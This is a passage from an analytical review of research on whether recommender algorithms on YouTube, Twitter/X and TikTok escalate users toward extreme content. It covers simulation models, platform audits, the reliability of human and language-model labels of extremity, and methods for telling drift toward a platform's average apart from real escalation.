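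The items in this theory are only labels, with no extremity of their own and no relation to each other, so the simulated system can't use a user's liking for one jazz video to predict whether she will like another. Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, objected that the theory leaves out the main thing recommenders do. They studied *matrix factorization*, a method that describes each user and each item by a short list of numbers. For films, an item's numbers might stand for how violent or how funny it is, and a user's for how much she cares about each. The system multiplies each of the user's numbers by the item's matching number and adds up the results to get a score. A higher score means a higher predicted chance that she will like the item, and makes the system more likely to show it.

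This way of scoring can produce a k well above 1. Suppose the only feature is how conspiratorial a video is, and a user has a mild taste for it, 0.3. A video at 0.3 scores 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, while a video at 0.9 scores 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. The stronger video ranks higher, although the milder one matches her taste better. In a real system, however, the software learns the features from people's behaviour. If people with mild tastes tend to stop watching the strongest videos, a well-trained model with enough features should learn this.

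Kalimeris and colleagues' main result depends on an assumption about users that they call drift. If the system predicts that a user will probably like an item, her true chance of liking it is higher than predicted, and if it predicts that she probably won't, her true chance is lower. With the moderate sensitivity used in many of their simulations, a predicted chance of 60% means a true chance of about 76%. The system raises its estimate to correct the error, but by then the true chance has risen again. They proved that under mild conditions this process never settles, and the numbers describing the user's tastes keep growing. In simulations with invented items and with real film and song ratings, the predicted chance of liking each item moved towards 0 or 1.

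One of these simulations comes close to Tufekci's story. The team made 1% of 100,000 items "problematic" by giving them very high values on every feature, and started with users whose tastes already leaned in that direction. The system first recommended ordinary items that suited those tastes, and these items then served as a "bridge" to the problematic ones. This happened even when only 0.1% of items were problematic. Because the simulation started with such users and had the drift built in, it shows that this path is possible but doesn't establish that YouTube had one.

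The paper also reports an experiment at Facebook that tested a remedy. The team selected people for whom videos likely to contain borderline nudity made up, on average, over a quarter of what Facebook's video recommender showed them in a week. It cut the ranking score of such videos to a tenth for about 37,000 of these people and changed nothing for another 37,000. Over three weeks the first group saw less and less of this material, as expected, but surprisingly their likes, comments and other interactions rose by as much as 2%. The experiment did not test the theory itself, because nobody measured whether the recommender had given either group a stronger taste for such videos in the first place.

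In *Echo Chambers in Collaborative Filtering Based Recommendation Systems*, Noordeh, Levin and colleagues (2020) simulated users drawn from MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings. In each round the system recommended up to 100 new films to each user, added them to the record as if the user had watched and rated them, and retrained itself. The team measured diversity as the average distance between films across 1,128 descriptive tags such as "futuristic" and "humorous". Diversity fell from 6.75 to 6.30 in ten rounds, about 7%. By round 40 one user was getting mostly science fiction and war films. The team also tried to raise diversity for a single user by changing only her own ratings, for instance by giving high marks to films far from anything she had watched, but this had little effect.

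Two features of the simulation make this result less alarming. The simulated users accepted every recommendation and gave exactly the rating the system had predicted, so the system was training on its own predictions. Each user also watched 4,000 films (40 rounds of 100), which would take a real person about eleven years at one a day. In any case, the recommendations became narrower, not necessarily more extreme, since a user could be shown mostly war films without those films becoming more extreme.

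### Does engagement ranking favour extreme or hostile posts?

These theories leave open whether real platforms show people more extreme items. The usual argument that they do is that platforms rank by engagement, and angry or extreme posts get more of it. Recent studies of Twitter, before and after it became X, support this fairly well for angry posts but much less clearly for extreme ones.

For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of 806 American users in February 2023, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts each user followed. The users rated the tweets without being told which list each came from. The algorithm's picks expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations, a measure of how much tweets vary), more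 hostility to the other political side (by 0.24) and a stronger lean to left or right (also by 0.24). Among political tweets alone, the gap in anger was 0.75 standard deviations. Users valued the algorithm's political tweets less than those from the chronological list, although they slightly preferred its picks overall.

This is good evidence that engagement ranking selected for divisive tweets, beyond the effect of people's choice of whom to follow. It does not show that k was above 1. The tweets were more partisan than those from accounts the user followed, but the study did not compare them with the user's own position, and it also counted strongly partisan tweets from the other side. The study also covers only one moment, and a feed that is always 0.24 standard deviations more partisan than the alternative is not necessarily growing more partisan.

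A French study comes closer to measuring k. Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi (2023), in *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems*, recorded what 463 volunteers saw on Twitter and compared it with everything the accounts they followed had posted. They placed those accounts on a scale from −1 (left) to +1 (right), using the political posts each had retweeted. An amplification of 50% means a group's share of the timeline was 50% higher than its share of the available posts.

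| Volunteers | Posts from accounts with similar politics | Posts from accounts further out on their own side |
|---|---|---|
| Left and centre-left (92 people) | +21% | −10% (could be anywhere from −28% to +7%) |
| Centre-right (33 people) | −24% | +88% (could be anywhere from +31% to +168%) |

For the left-leaning volunteers, Twitter favoured posts that matched their views but did not favour more extreme ones. That looks like congenial exposure with k at about 1 or slightly below. The centre-right volunteers got the pattern that critics fear, but there were only 33 of them, and too few far-right users took part for the team to study. All the participants were volunteers using desktop computers. This sample is too limited to support much of a conclusion about conservatives in general, but the effect is large enough to justify repeating the study with more of them.

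Bouchaud and colleagues also found that insults, threats and obscenities were about 49% more common in timelines than in the posts available. Only 2.2% of the available posts were toxic, so the share in timelines was a little over 3%.

In August 2026, Bonk (2026), in *Study Finds X Algorithm Prioritizes Ragebait That Disproportionately Impacts Democrats*, and other reporters revived the idea that X promotes anger when they covered a new study. For that study, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked 715 American users in autumn 2024 how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and security, and used a language model to judge which values the posts in their feeds expressed. They did not measure rage. Posts from the accounts people followed tended to match their values, with an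 average correlation of 0.30 (1 would be a perfect match and −1 a perfect reversal). But the values that X's ranking promoted had a slight negative correlation with users' own, at −0.15. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a repeat of the study the Republican figure was slightly positive.

Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are responsible. People mostly like and repost what fits their values, but Democrats tended to reply to posts that clashed with theirs, and X's 2023 code weighted a predicted reply 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. Someone who argues with posts she hates would then be shown more of them. This loop is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The team had 961 usable likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, and only 6.8% of engagement was replies, so the pattern may rest on about 65 replies. They say the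 explanation still needs a causal test. Bouchaud and colleagues' data don't fit it well either, because the tweets with the highest reply rates almost vanished from timelines (−97%), perhaps because Twitter favoured fresh posts over ones that had already spread widely.

X's ranking promoted posts about tradition, security and following rules, and demoted posts about caring for others. A simpler explanation for the partisan gap is that if it did this for everybody, Democrats would see more posts that clashed with their values even if the software had learned nothing about what annoys them. Ziv Epstein, asked about the gap in *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (Gault, 2026), acknowledged that there may just be more right-wing content on X. This fits a 2023 experiment in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026),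 which found that the algorithm promoted conservative content and demoted posts by traditional media.

A feed can tilt content to one side without pushing every user towards the extremes. Suppose a feed moves everyone's content 0.2 to the right on a scale from −1 to +1. A conservative whose content averaged +0.5 now sees an average of +0.7, which is more extreme, while a liberal at −0.5 now sees −0.3, which is milder. If the liberal sees more of her opponents, her feed is becoming less of an echo chamber in the ordinary sense, even if she gets angry at them.

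X's algorithm may have changed since these studies. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, said that the company adjusted it after the findings came out and that recommendations of ragebait have fallen by an order of magnitude, according to IT之家's *斯坦福大学研究：X平台算法会优先推送“煽动愤怒情绪”的内容，以提高用户互动率* (2026), a Chinese news report.

### Would a recommender gain by changing people's tastes?

A more worrying possibility is that a system might push people towards extremes because doing so pays off later. The argument goes like this:

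1. The system earns its reward from engagement over a long period.
2. What a person sees now affects what she will click on later.
3. Some changes in her tastes would make her click more.
4. So a system that is good enough at earning its reward will show her things that change her tastes in those ways.

A recommender can push users towards extremes without anyone intending it. Suppose it can show a user either a mild channel or a strong one. Users click on the mild channel 50% of the time, no matter how often they see it. They click on the strong one only 30% of the time at first, but the rate rises by one percentage point with each showing until it reaches 90%. A system that maximizes only the next click will always choose the mild channel. Over 100 showings, though, the mild channel gets 50 clicks and the strong one about 72. The strong channel's total doesn't catch up until the 41st showing,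 so the system will choose it only if it maximizes clicks over more than 41 showings.

One of the five recommenders that Jiang and colleagues simulated ignored what the user currently liked and showed her the items that would shift her interests most. This maximized her clicks in the long run, but also drove her interests away from their starting point faster than the other four did.

Real recommenders mostly don't plan ahead, and training a model to predict the next click doesn't favour the strong channel. But companies also choose between versions of their software by running trials on users, and Milli and colleagues note that they look for versions that keep people coming back. A version that happened to shift tastes in a profitable direction could win such a trial even if none of its models planned ahead. The trial would have to run long enough for the benefit of the shift to appear,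 however, and in the example a short trial would favour the wrong channel.

Step 3 is harder to defend, because nothing in the argument shows that the profitable tastes are extreme. A person who comes to love cooking videos may click just as reliably as one who comes to love conspiracy theories, and advertisers presumably prefer her. Extreme material may even drive people away. At Facebook, showing less borderline nudity *raised* interactions, and Milli and colleagues cite an experiment on Twitter in which moving hostile political posts down the feed did not reduce likes or shares. Both results count against the common assumption that platforms must lose engagement whenever they show less extreme content, though neither settles the matter. The Facebook trial lasted three weeks and had nothing to do with politics.

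So any recommender that optimises over a long enough period seems to have an incentive to change users' tastes, but the claim that this incentive pushes them towards extremes needs separate evidence. When Milli and colleagues re-sorted tweets by what users said they wanted to see, the feed became less angry and less partisan, mostly because it dropped tweets from the other side. Hostility towards the user's opponents stayed about the same. Giving people what they say they want might therefore make their feeds less angry but more of an echo chamber.

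### What ranking teaches creators

The discussion so far treats the stock of posts and videos as fixed, but creators can see which of their posts do well and adjust. Clementson (2026) argues in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* that ranking gradually changes what is available to everyone, because people who post learn from it "what travels".

Creators who move outwards in search of an audience could cause escalation even if the system never favours extreme items for a given user. Suppose the system always shows a user the item closest to her own position, which should keep k near 1. If all the creators on a topic have moved out to 0.40 or beyond, a user at 0.30 will get items at 0.40. She will drift up towards 0.40 and stop there. If the creators keep moving outwards, she will follow them.

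The most common kind of experiment switches some users to a chronological feed and compares them with the rest. It would also fail to detect the supply route, because both groups see posts by people who have learned to write for the algorithm. Milli and colleagues concede that the chronological tweets they used as a baseline may already have been angrier than they would have been on a Twitter without ranking. Clementson uses the same point to explain how small effects on individual users could coexist with serious harm to public debate. The algorithm can also affect the chronological feed through the accounts people follow. Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithmic feed led people to follow conservative activists, and that they kept following them after the algorithm was switched off.

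Still, the case for the supply route is mostly reasoning so far. Clementson's article is a commentary, and Milli and colleagues raise the idea as a limitation of their data, so neither tracked what creators posted as the ranking changed. Creators also had reasons to be provocative long before software ranked their work, as the history of tabloid newspapers shows. Ranking gives them mixed incentives, too. In early 2023, Twitter gave a large boost to accounts that rarely posted and held back those that posted more than ten times a day, so creators had little to gain from constantly picking fights. The change that Bier described at X could test whether creators learn from the ranking. If they do, ragebait should become less common over the following months, including in the chronological feed.

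## How the extremity of content is measured

The k model assumes that every video has a known position between 0 and 1. For real videos, researchers have to assign that position. They may ask experts to classify the channel, look at who shares the video, predict a score from its title and description, or have people or language models judge the content. These methods can give different positions for the same video.

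### Expert lists of channels

One method uses expert lists of channels and gives every video the label of its channel. *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2023), a study of what 1,181 Americans watched in 2020, merged lists from academics, journalists and monitoring groups. The merged list had 290 "extremist" channels, such as those of white supremacists, and 322 "alternative" channels, which try to legitimize discredited views by presenting them as marginalized.

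Only 77 of the alternative channels appeared on more than one of the three source lists, so most got their label from a single team. The experts didn't necessarily disagree about the other channels, because the lists had different aims. Joe Rogan's channel alone made up 26% of the time participants spent on alternative channels, so that total depends heavily on whether his channel counts as alternative. Most of the listed channels belong to the American right, so this method would barely detect a path of recommendations that led to Islamist videos.

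Coverage can change along a path, too. For *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) sent 100,000 sock puppets down recommendation paths. The expert lists they used, which include harmless channels, covered 37.9% of the channels at depth 1 but only 21.6% at depth 20. Suppose 5% of channels were extreme at every depth, and the lists covered extreme channels at the same rate as other channels. The researchers would count 1.9% of channels as extreme at depth 1 and 1.1% at depth 20, an apparent fall of over 40% caused entirely by the change in coverage.

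Channel labels also hide movement within a channel. If a viewer moves from a channel's interviews about tax to its rants about immigrants, the measured extremity stays the same. Chen and colleagues recommend checking their results with scores for individual videos.

### Scoring a video by its audience

Haroon and colleagues did score individual videos, using Twitter. They found the people who had tweeted a video and counted the well-known partisan figures whom those people followed. If R is the number of right-wing figures and L the number of left-wing ones, then

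slant = (R − L)/(R + L)

If the count is 30 on the right and 10 on the left, the slant is (30 − 10)/(30 + 10), or +0.5, on a scale from −1 to +1. The team scored a video only if the count was above 12, and divided the scale into five bands, with cut-offs at −0.6, −0.2, +0.2 and +0.6.

The formula measures how one-sided a video's audience is, not how extreme the video is. A dull speech by a Republican senator about farm subsidies and a call for a race war could both score +1 if only Republicans tweeted them. An extreme video might score 0 if one side shared it in admiration and the other in horror. Videos that few people tweet get no score, and these probably include some of the most extreme material. In *Whose Side Are You On?*, Haroon, Wojcieszak and Chhabra (2025) acknowledge this gap for niche videos and add that Twitter's data became expensive to collect at scale after Twitter became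 X.

### Predicting a score from metadata

In *Echo Chambers, Rabbit Holes, and Algorithmic Bias*, Brown, Bisbee and colleagues (2022) scored videos using data from Reddit, a discussion site, rather than tweets. They first placed about 62,000 videos on a left-right scale according to how well each did in different political forums, so that videos popular in the same forums ended up close together. They then trained a language model to predict a video's position from its title, channel name, description and tags. The model can score any political video, even one that nobody has shared.

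This is still an audience score, because the model learned from what Reddit users liked. Its scores correlated at 0.66 with human placements, after the team excluded videos that raters found unpolitical or placed on opposite sides. When raters judged which of two videos was more conservative, they agreed with the score over 75% of the time if the videos were more than 1 point apart. The test videos spanned about 3.4 points. Raters agreed with the score less often on pairs with closer scores, and a gradual drift along a path of recommendations would consist of steps much smaller than 1 point.

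### Human raters and language models

People can judge what a video contains, but they often disagree about whether it is extreme. In *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems* (Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi et al., 2026), two research assistants judged which of 300 YouTube videos were conspiratorial or extreme. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's κ, was 0.44, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If chance gave 50% agreement, a κ of 0.44 would mean they agreed on 72% of the videos. Political leaning is easier to judge. In *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026), Yan and Wu sorted 100 comments into left, right and neutral with a κ of 0.78.

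Language models also match human judgments more closely on slant than on extremity. Ghasemian and colleagues used a prompt to score slant, and the scores had a correlation of 0.92 with human ratings. For conspiratorial or extreme content, three models' agreement with the final human labels was only κ = 0.41 to 0.44, about the same as the agreement between the two assistants. A better model may not help much, because the category is vague.

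The models also erred in different directions. GPT-4o-mini found 88% of the problematic videos, but 38% of the videos it flagged were false alarms. Claude Sonnet 5 found only 57%, and 27% of the videos it flagged were false alarms. On these figures, GPT-4o-mini would flag about 42% more videos than the human labelers did, and Claude Sonnet 5 about 22% fewer. A team that switched from Claude Sonnet 5 to GPT-4o-mini halfway through a study would therefore see a large rise in problematic videos even if the content had not changed.

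Models rate plain partisanship well. *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026) compared five models' ratings of 250 news segments with human ratings and found R² values of 0.75 to 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect match.

A model's ratings also depend on the input it receives. *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models* (Saffari and Pierri, 2026) compared four models with native speakers who had judged 300 TikTok videos harmful or not. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached an agreement of κ = 0.42 when it received eight still frames with the caption and transcript, but only 0.17 with the text alone. In the main study, harm rates were 3 to 12 percentage points higher when it received the whole video instead of the frames. But more input isn't always better. *What Does the Model See?* (Pipal, Vogel and Wack, 2026)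 tested six models on German news videos, and three did better with extracted text and three with video.

The channel's name is a particularly problematic input because it can change how a model labels the same title. *Whose Side Are You On?* used GPT-4o to sort YouTube videos into liberal, neutral and conservative. It was 64% accurate with titles alone, and 74% accurate with the channel name and some worked examples added. But GPT-4o labelled "Haberman says Trump has been diminished but isn't dead politically" neutral from the title alone, and liberal when it was also given the channel name, CNN. The second label may be right, but it depends on the channel, so it shares the weakness of channel labels. The 74% was also measured against the Twitter-based slant, which has errors of its own. An expert who labelled 561 of the videos agreed with GPT-4o on 79% of them.

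### Four things "extreme" can mean

Raters may disagree partly because "extreme" can refer to a position far from the political centre, a hostile tone, false claims or support for violence. Content can be extreme in one of these senses but not another. An economist who calmly proposes abolishing income tax is far from the centre but not hostile. A comedian who degrades women may never mention politics. Someone selling a miracle cure for cancer can make dangerous false claims while being warm and apolitical, and a person with moderate views on tax and immigration can still call for a local official to be shot.

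Many measures of extremity group different kinds of content together. Haroon and colleagues counted channels as "problematic" if expert lists labeled them QAnon or white identitarian, but also if the lists labeled them socialist or religious conservative. If the share of problematic channels rises, viewers may be getting more conspiracy theories or just more religious conservative content. Yan and Wu's codebook distinguished praise for Democrats from attacks on Republicans, but they then merged both into "left-leaning". That suited their question about which side the content favored, though it would hide a shift from praise to attacks.

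In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) recorded which side of an issue each video took. On this measure, a video expressing doubts about one vaccine and a video calling all vaccination mass murder both count as against vaccination, so a feed could move from the first to the second without any recorded drift.

Researchers can measure the extremity of a political position separately from the emotion it is expressed with. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the political messages people send to chatbots, measures extremity as distance from the centre on economic and social axes, and rates emotional intensity separately. The result can depend on which dimension a researcher picks. In the Twitter study by Milli and colleagues, ranking raised anger about twice as much as it raised partisanship.

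### Problems with the scale

A slant score cannot go above +1, so a user at +0.95 can rise by at most 0.05, while one at +0.3 can double her distance from the centre. An audit of very partisan accounts may therefore find little rise even if the videos become much more extreme.

Haroon and colleagues restricted the range further. To test whether very right-wing sock puppets got more extreme recommendations, they averaged only the videos in the very-right band, from +0.6 to +1. Suppose half of a puppet's recommendations start at +0.3 and half at +0.8, and later all are at +0.8. The average within the band stays at +0.8, although the average of all the videos rises from +0.55 to +0.8. The team also tracked the share of very-right videos, which would rise from half to all in this example, so readers need both figures.

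Categories create a different problem, because the distances between them are not equal. If a researcher numbers the five bands from 1 to 5 and averages them, a move from +0.59 to +0.61 counts as a whole point, while a move from +0.21 to +0.59 counts as nothing. Researchers also have to choose the cut-offs. A video scoring +0.25 was "right" in the 2023 audit but "neutral" in *Whose Side Are You On?*, which used the same kind of score with cut-offs at ±0.33. It is even harder to tell whether the step from mainstream to alternative channels is as large as the step from alternative to extremist ones.

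The political centre is also not always in the middle of the scale. *Whose Advantage?* (2022) scored videos from 0 to 1 by the politics of the people who first shared them on Twitter, then used expert channel labels to locate the centre. For videos about gun control, the centre ran from 0.478 to 0.716. These limits are uncertain because the labelled sample had only 13 centre videos, but a researcher who took 0.5 as the centre would have treated many centrist videos as right-wing.

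The centre also varies by country and over time. Tax-funded health care for everyone is a left-wing demand in the United States but close to a consensus in Britain. In 2005 the Colorado groups argued over civil unions for same-sex couples, which many Americans would now consider a half-measure. Over several years, a fixed scale can show a rise in extremity just because public opinion has shifted. An audience-based score shifts with its audience, so it may miss a real change in the content.

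### Moving right and moving outwards

Let s be the slant of what a user sees, and let g be +1 if she is on the right and −1 if she is on the left. A rise in s is movement to the right. A rise in |s|, the size of s without its sign, is movement away from the centre. A rise in g × s is movement towards her own side's extreme.

Recommendations can become more extreme without moving towards the user's own side. If a liberal's recommendations go from −0.2 to +0.4, they have moved to the right and are twice as far from the centre, but g × s, which measures slant towards the user's own side, has fallen from 0.2 to −0.4. Only a rise in g × s would count towards an echo chamber in the strict sense. Averaging slant over many users can also hide a rise in extremity. If conservatives' recommendations move 0.2 to the right and those of an equal number of liberals move 0.2 to the left, the average slant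 stays the same while everyone's recommendations become more extreme.

Brown and colleagues reported that YouTube pushed users of every ideology towards moderately conservative videos, which means towards the centre for a very conservative user.

Here is an invented path of five videos, all interviews from one show, which an expert list classes as "alternative":

| Depth | Guest | Slant | Distance from centre | Channel type |
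|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Revolutionary socialist | −0.8 | 0.8 | Alternative |
| 1 | Union organizer | −0.6 | 0.6 | Alternative |
| 2 | Progressive member of Congress | −0.4 | 0.4 | Alternative |
| 3 | Centre-left economist | −0.2 | 0.2 | Alternative |
| 4 | Non-partisan election official | 0.0 | 0.0 | Alternative |

Slant rises at every step, distance from the centre falls, and channel type stays the same. Three researchers using different scores could therefore correctly report that the path drifts to the right, becomes more moderate or doesn't change. Suppose the host is friendly to the socialist, grows ruder with each guest, and finally screams at the election official and tells viewers where he lives. The most hostile video would then be the one with a slant of zero, but none of the three scores measures hostility.

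### How label errors change a trend

Even a score of the right thing contains errors, and errors in yes-or-no labels usually make a real trend look smaller. Suppose a share p of videos is extreme. A model flags a fraction d of the extreme videos and, wrongly, a fraction f of the others. The share it reports is

dp + f(1 − p) = f + (d − f)p

so any real change in p shows up multiplied by d − f. Kotte (2026), in *Two Wrongs, No Right*, tested three small open models on tweets. One of them, Zephyr, flagged 68.4% of the hateful tweets and 23.9% of the others, which makes d − f about 0.45. With those error rates, a real rise in hateful content from 10% to 20% would look like a rise from 28% to 33%. Zephyr nevertheless reported that 43.0% of the test tweets were hateful, which was exactly right, because its two kinds of error happened to cancel out. A researcher who checked only the total would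 have trusted it.

With a numerical score such as slant, random errors average out over many videos, but a bias towards the middle does not. Kotte found such a bias. In a set of tweets about abortion, 67.5% were opposed to it, but with a plain prompt the three models labelled only 28% to 44% as opposed, partly because they labelled too many tweets neutral. Larger models may do better, but a model with this bias would understate escalation where it was strongest.

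Errors that change along the path can create the appearance of a trend where there is none. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) gives the general condition for an unbiased estimate, which here requires the errors to average zero at every depth. Suppose 10% of videos are extreme at every depth and the model always catches 80% of them, but its false alarm rate rises from 5% at depth 1 to 15% at depth 20, perhaps because the deeper videos have worse transcripts. The reported share of extreme videos would rise from 12.5% to 21.5%. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) found that analyses using uncorrected model labels reported a nonexistent effect 30% to 38% of the time, compared with the 5% usually allowed.

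### What a score needs before it can support a claim of escalation

Labels with high overall accuracy can still produce misleading statistical results. For each model and type of label, Pipal and colleagues checked whether the input that gave the most accurate labels also came closest to the statistical relationships found with human labels. It did in only 17 of 42 comparisons. Even with each model's most accurate input, 45% of the estimated shares were off by more than ten percentage points.

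A researcher should therefore check the score against human ratings of the property her claim is about, using videos like those in her study. Pecher and colleagues report that GPT-4.1 identified a video's stance with 90% to 100% accuracy, depending on the topic. But they found their test videos by searching for phrases such as "proof earth is flat", which probably turns up clearer cases than a TikTok feed does.

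The check also has to include videos from every group the study compares. If the claim is about depth, raters need to see videos from every depth, without knowing the depth or the channel. Saffari and Pierri balanced their 300 test videos by country and by the age of the simulated user, but not by whether the videos came from scrolling or searching, which they also compared. When they corrected for the model's errors in each country, France's estimated harm rate for 40-year-olds rose to about 49% and overtook Italy's, at 38%. A small sample could miss a sizable difference in error rates between groups. With 100 videos at each of two depths and an error rate of about 20%, the margin of error on that difference is roughly 11 percentage points.

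If the claim is about users who are already partisan, raters should also compare pairs of items scored near the end of the scale, such as +0.7 and +0.9, to see whether the score orders them correctly. The researcher should use the same model and prompt throughout, and check which items the model refuses to label. Gemini refused only 1.1% of Saffari and Pierri's videos, but these included the most explicit ones, so labels were missing at the extreme end.

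The human ratings can then help correct the results. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) lists software that estimates a model's errors from a human-labelled sample and adjusts the later analysis. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, one such method brought the rate of false findings back to the expected 5% with as few as 100 human labels. But with 1,000 human labels, using those labels alone gave the best balance between false findings and missed ones, so a team that can collect that many may not need the model's labels.

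## Why a rise along a path does not by itself show escalation

Suppose a researcher can measure extremity perfectly. She starts from an ordinary news report, follows the recommendations and finds that extreme videos become more common with each step. This may still not be escalation, because the same rise would appear if the platform recommended a few extreme videos to everybody and she happened to start where there were none.

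### A recommender with fixed odds

An invented recommender shows how this happens. It classes every item as mainstream, partisan or extreme, and picks the next item by looking only at the current one:

| Current item | Next is mainstream | Next is partisan | Next is extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 95% | 4.5% | 0.5% |
| Partisan | 30% | 65% | 5% |
| Extreme | 10% | 40% | 50% |

These odds are the same for every user and at every depth. The system keeps no watch history, so it can't learn a user's tastes or push her further as she goes on.

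A path that starts from a mainstream item has a 0.5% chance of being at an extreme one at depth 1. It can reach an extreme item at depth 2 from a mainstream item (0.95 × 0.005), a partisan one (0.045 × 0.05) or another extreme one (0.005 × 0.5), and these chances add up to 0.95%. Repeating the sum gives the share of paths at an extreme item at each depth:

| Depth | Mainstream seed | Partisan seed | Extreme seed |
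|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 1 | 0.5% | 5.0% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.95% | 5.9% | 27% |
| 3 | 1.3% | 5.5% | 16% |
| 10 | 2.1% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| Long run | 2.2% | 2.2% | 2.2% |

All three columns end at 2.2% because, at that share, as many paths leave extreme items as arrive at them. An auditor who used only mainstream seeds would report that extreme content quadrupled between depth 1 and depth 10, while one who used only extreme seeds would report that it almost vanished. Both changes come from paths moving toward the platform's average, not from the system radicalizing one user and moderating the other.

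Some common measures can't distinguish this drift from escalation. In a 2022 paper on their YouTube audit, Haroon and colleagues defined radicalization at a given depth as the ratio of extreme recommendations there to those at the start of the path. For mainstream seeds in the invented system, that ratio is above 4 by depth 10. The YouTube audit had a partial safeguard because it used accounts with different political histories. Left-wing accounts got more left-wing videos as they went deeper and right-wing accounts got more right-wing ones, which would be hard to explain by drift to one shared average.

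The share of paths that have *ever* reached an extreme item is even less useful as a sign of escalation, because it can never fall. In the invented system, about 17% of paths from mainstream seeds have reached an extreme item by depth 20 and 64% by depth 100, although at most 2.2% of those paths are at an extreme item at any one depth.

Cakmak, Agarwal and Poudel (2025), in *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in YouTube Shorts*, found what looks like a drift toward the platform's average content, in this case away from politics. They opened about 4,500 Shorts, each in a fresh browser with no history, and scrolled through 50 recommendations. When the first video was about the South China Sea dispute or Taiwan's 2024 election, the recommendations turned mostly to entertainment at the first step. When the first video came from a general mix of Shorts, which was already mostly entertainment, little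 changed. They see this as a bias against political topics. They may be right, because the small share of politics in the general mix also fell to nearly zero. But they built that mix by searching for YouTube's content categories, so it may have had more politics than the platform normally shows.

### Telling drift from escalation

The easiest check is to use seeds of every kind. If paths from mainstream seeds rise and paths from extreme seeds fall towards the same level, that is drift. If the extreme share keeps rising on paths already above that level, drift can't explain it. Researchers can't tell the two apart with only one kind of seed, and their choice of seed also strongly affects how much extreme content they find. *Characterizing Abhorrent, Misinformative, and Mistargeted Content on YouTube* (2021) describes five-step random walks through two networks of recommendations, one built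 from videos related to incels (an online community of men who call themselves involuntarily celibate) and one from control videos. As expected, walks through the first network included more incel-related videos.

A more direct check holds the current item fixed. The researcher picks one partisan video and records what the system recommends after it to an account that reaches it at depth 2 and to one that reaches it at depth 40. In the invented system, the chance of an extreme recommendation is 5% at both depths. If it were 9% at depth 40, something besides the current video would be affecting the recommendations, probably the account's history. She can test history separately by having one account watch thirty mainstream videos and another watch thirty extreme ones before both open the same partisan video.

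In *Tubes & Bubbles*, Roth, Mazières and Menezes (2020) calculated the odds table for YouTube without personalization, measuring how often each kind of video led to recommendations of each other kind. Political and news videos mostly led to more of the same, as did music. But videos with a poor ratio of likes to dislikes tended to lead to better-liked ones. Because they looked at single steps from each kind of video, their results depend much less on the mix of seeds than a plot of averages against depth would.

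A recommender with memory doesn't always bring users back to a common average. In *Modeling Rabbit-Holes on YouTube*, Le Merrer, Tredan and Yesilkanat (2023) simulated one that stores the last ten videos each user watched. If five of the ten are of a type called B, the next recommendation is a B video half the time. The simulated users watched every video it recommended. B videos made up about 10% of their histories at first, but eventually each user was recommended either only B videos or none. The fixed-item check would detect this, because what follows a given video also depends on the nine before it.

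How long past viewing affects YouTube's recommendations depends on whether they appear in the sidebar or on the homepage. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, had some bots watch 30 videos from the history of a heavy far-right viewer and others watch 120, then switched them all to a moderate viewer's history. The sidebar moved to moderate videos equally fast for both groups, but the homepage took longer to adjust for the bots that had watched 120.

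Even a clear effect of watch history isn't necessarily escalation, because the system may only be learning what the user likes. Le Merrer and colleagues tested this on YouTube. Some of their bots watched twenty videos in a row from a children's channel, while control bots watched random videos from the homepage. Children's videos rose from about 6% to 59% of the first group's homepage recommendations and stayed at 6% for the control group. Almost all of the rise came within the first three videos, and then it stopped. Recommendations for a new account that watches partisan videos would presumably show a similar jump, so a researcher who stopped after three videos could easily mistake it for the start of a continuing rise.

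### Compared with what?

A system with fixed odds can still cause escalation if the user would have seen less extreme content without it, so the researcher has to say what she would have seen instead. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2022), in *What Will "Amplification" Mean in Court?*, argue that no baseline is obviously natural or impartial. Each one answers a different question, and the answers can conflict. The percentages here are invented:

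| Baseline | Question it answers | Extreme share under the baseline | Effect of a recommender at 2.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | Does the system favour extreme items over the rest of the catalogue? | 1% | Raises it |
| Popularity | Does personalization add extreme content to what everyone would get? | 0.3% | Raises it |
| Time order | Does ranking add extreme content to a feed of the newest posts? | 3% | Lowers it |
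| Subscriptions | Do recommendations add extreme content to what the user signed up for? | 2.2% | None |
| The user's own choices | Would she see less extreme content if she found things herself? | 4% | Lowers it |

Random choice is easy to calculate, but it poorly reflects how people use a platform. When Roth and colleagues drew 50 YouTube videos at random, half had 115 views or fewer. Choosing by popularity is more realistic, but what is popular depends partly on what the recommender has already promoted. Popular items can also be harsher than personalized recommendations. *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems* (2025) reports that, with data on films, recommending the most popular titles produced the most warnings for blood and gore, and a personalized recommender produced the fewest.

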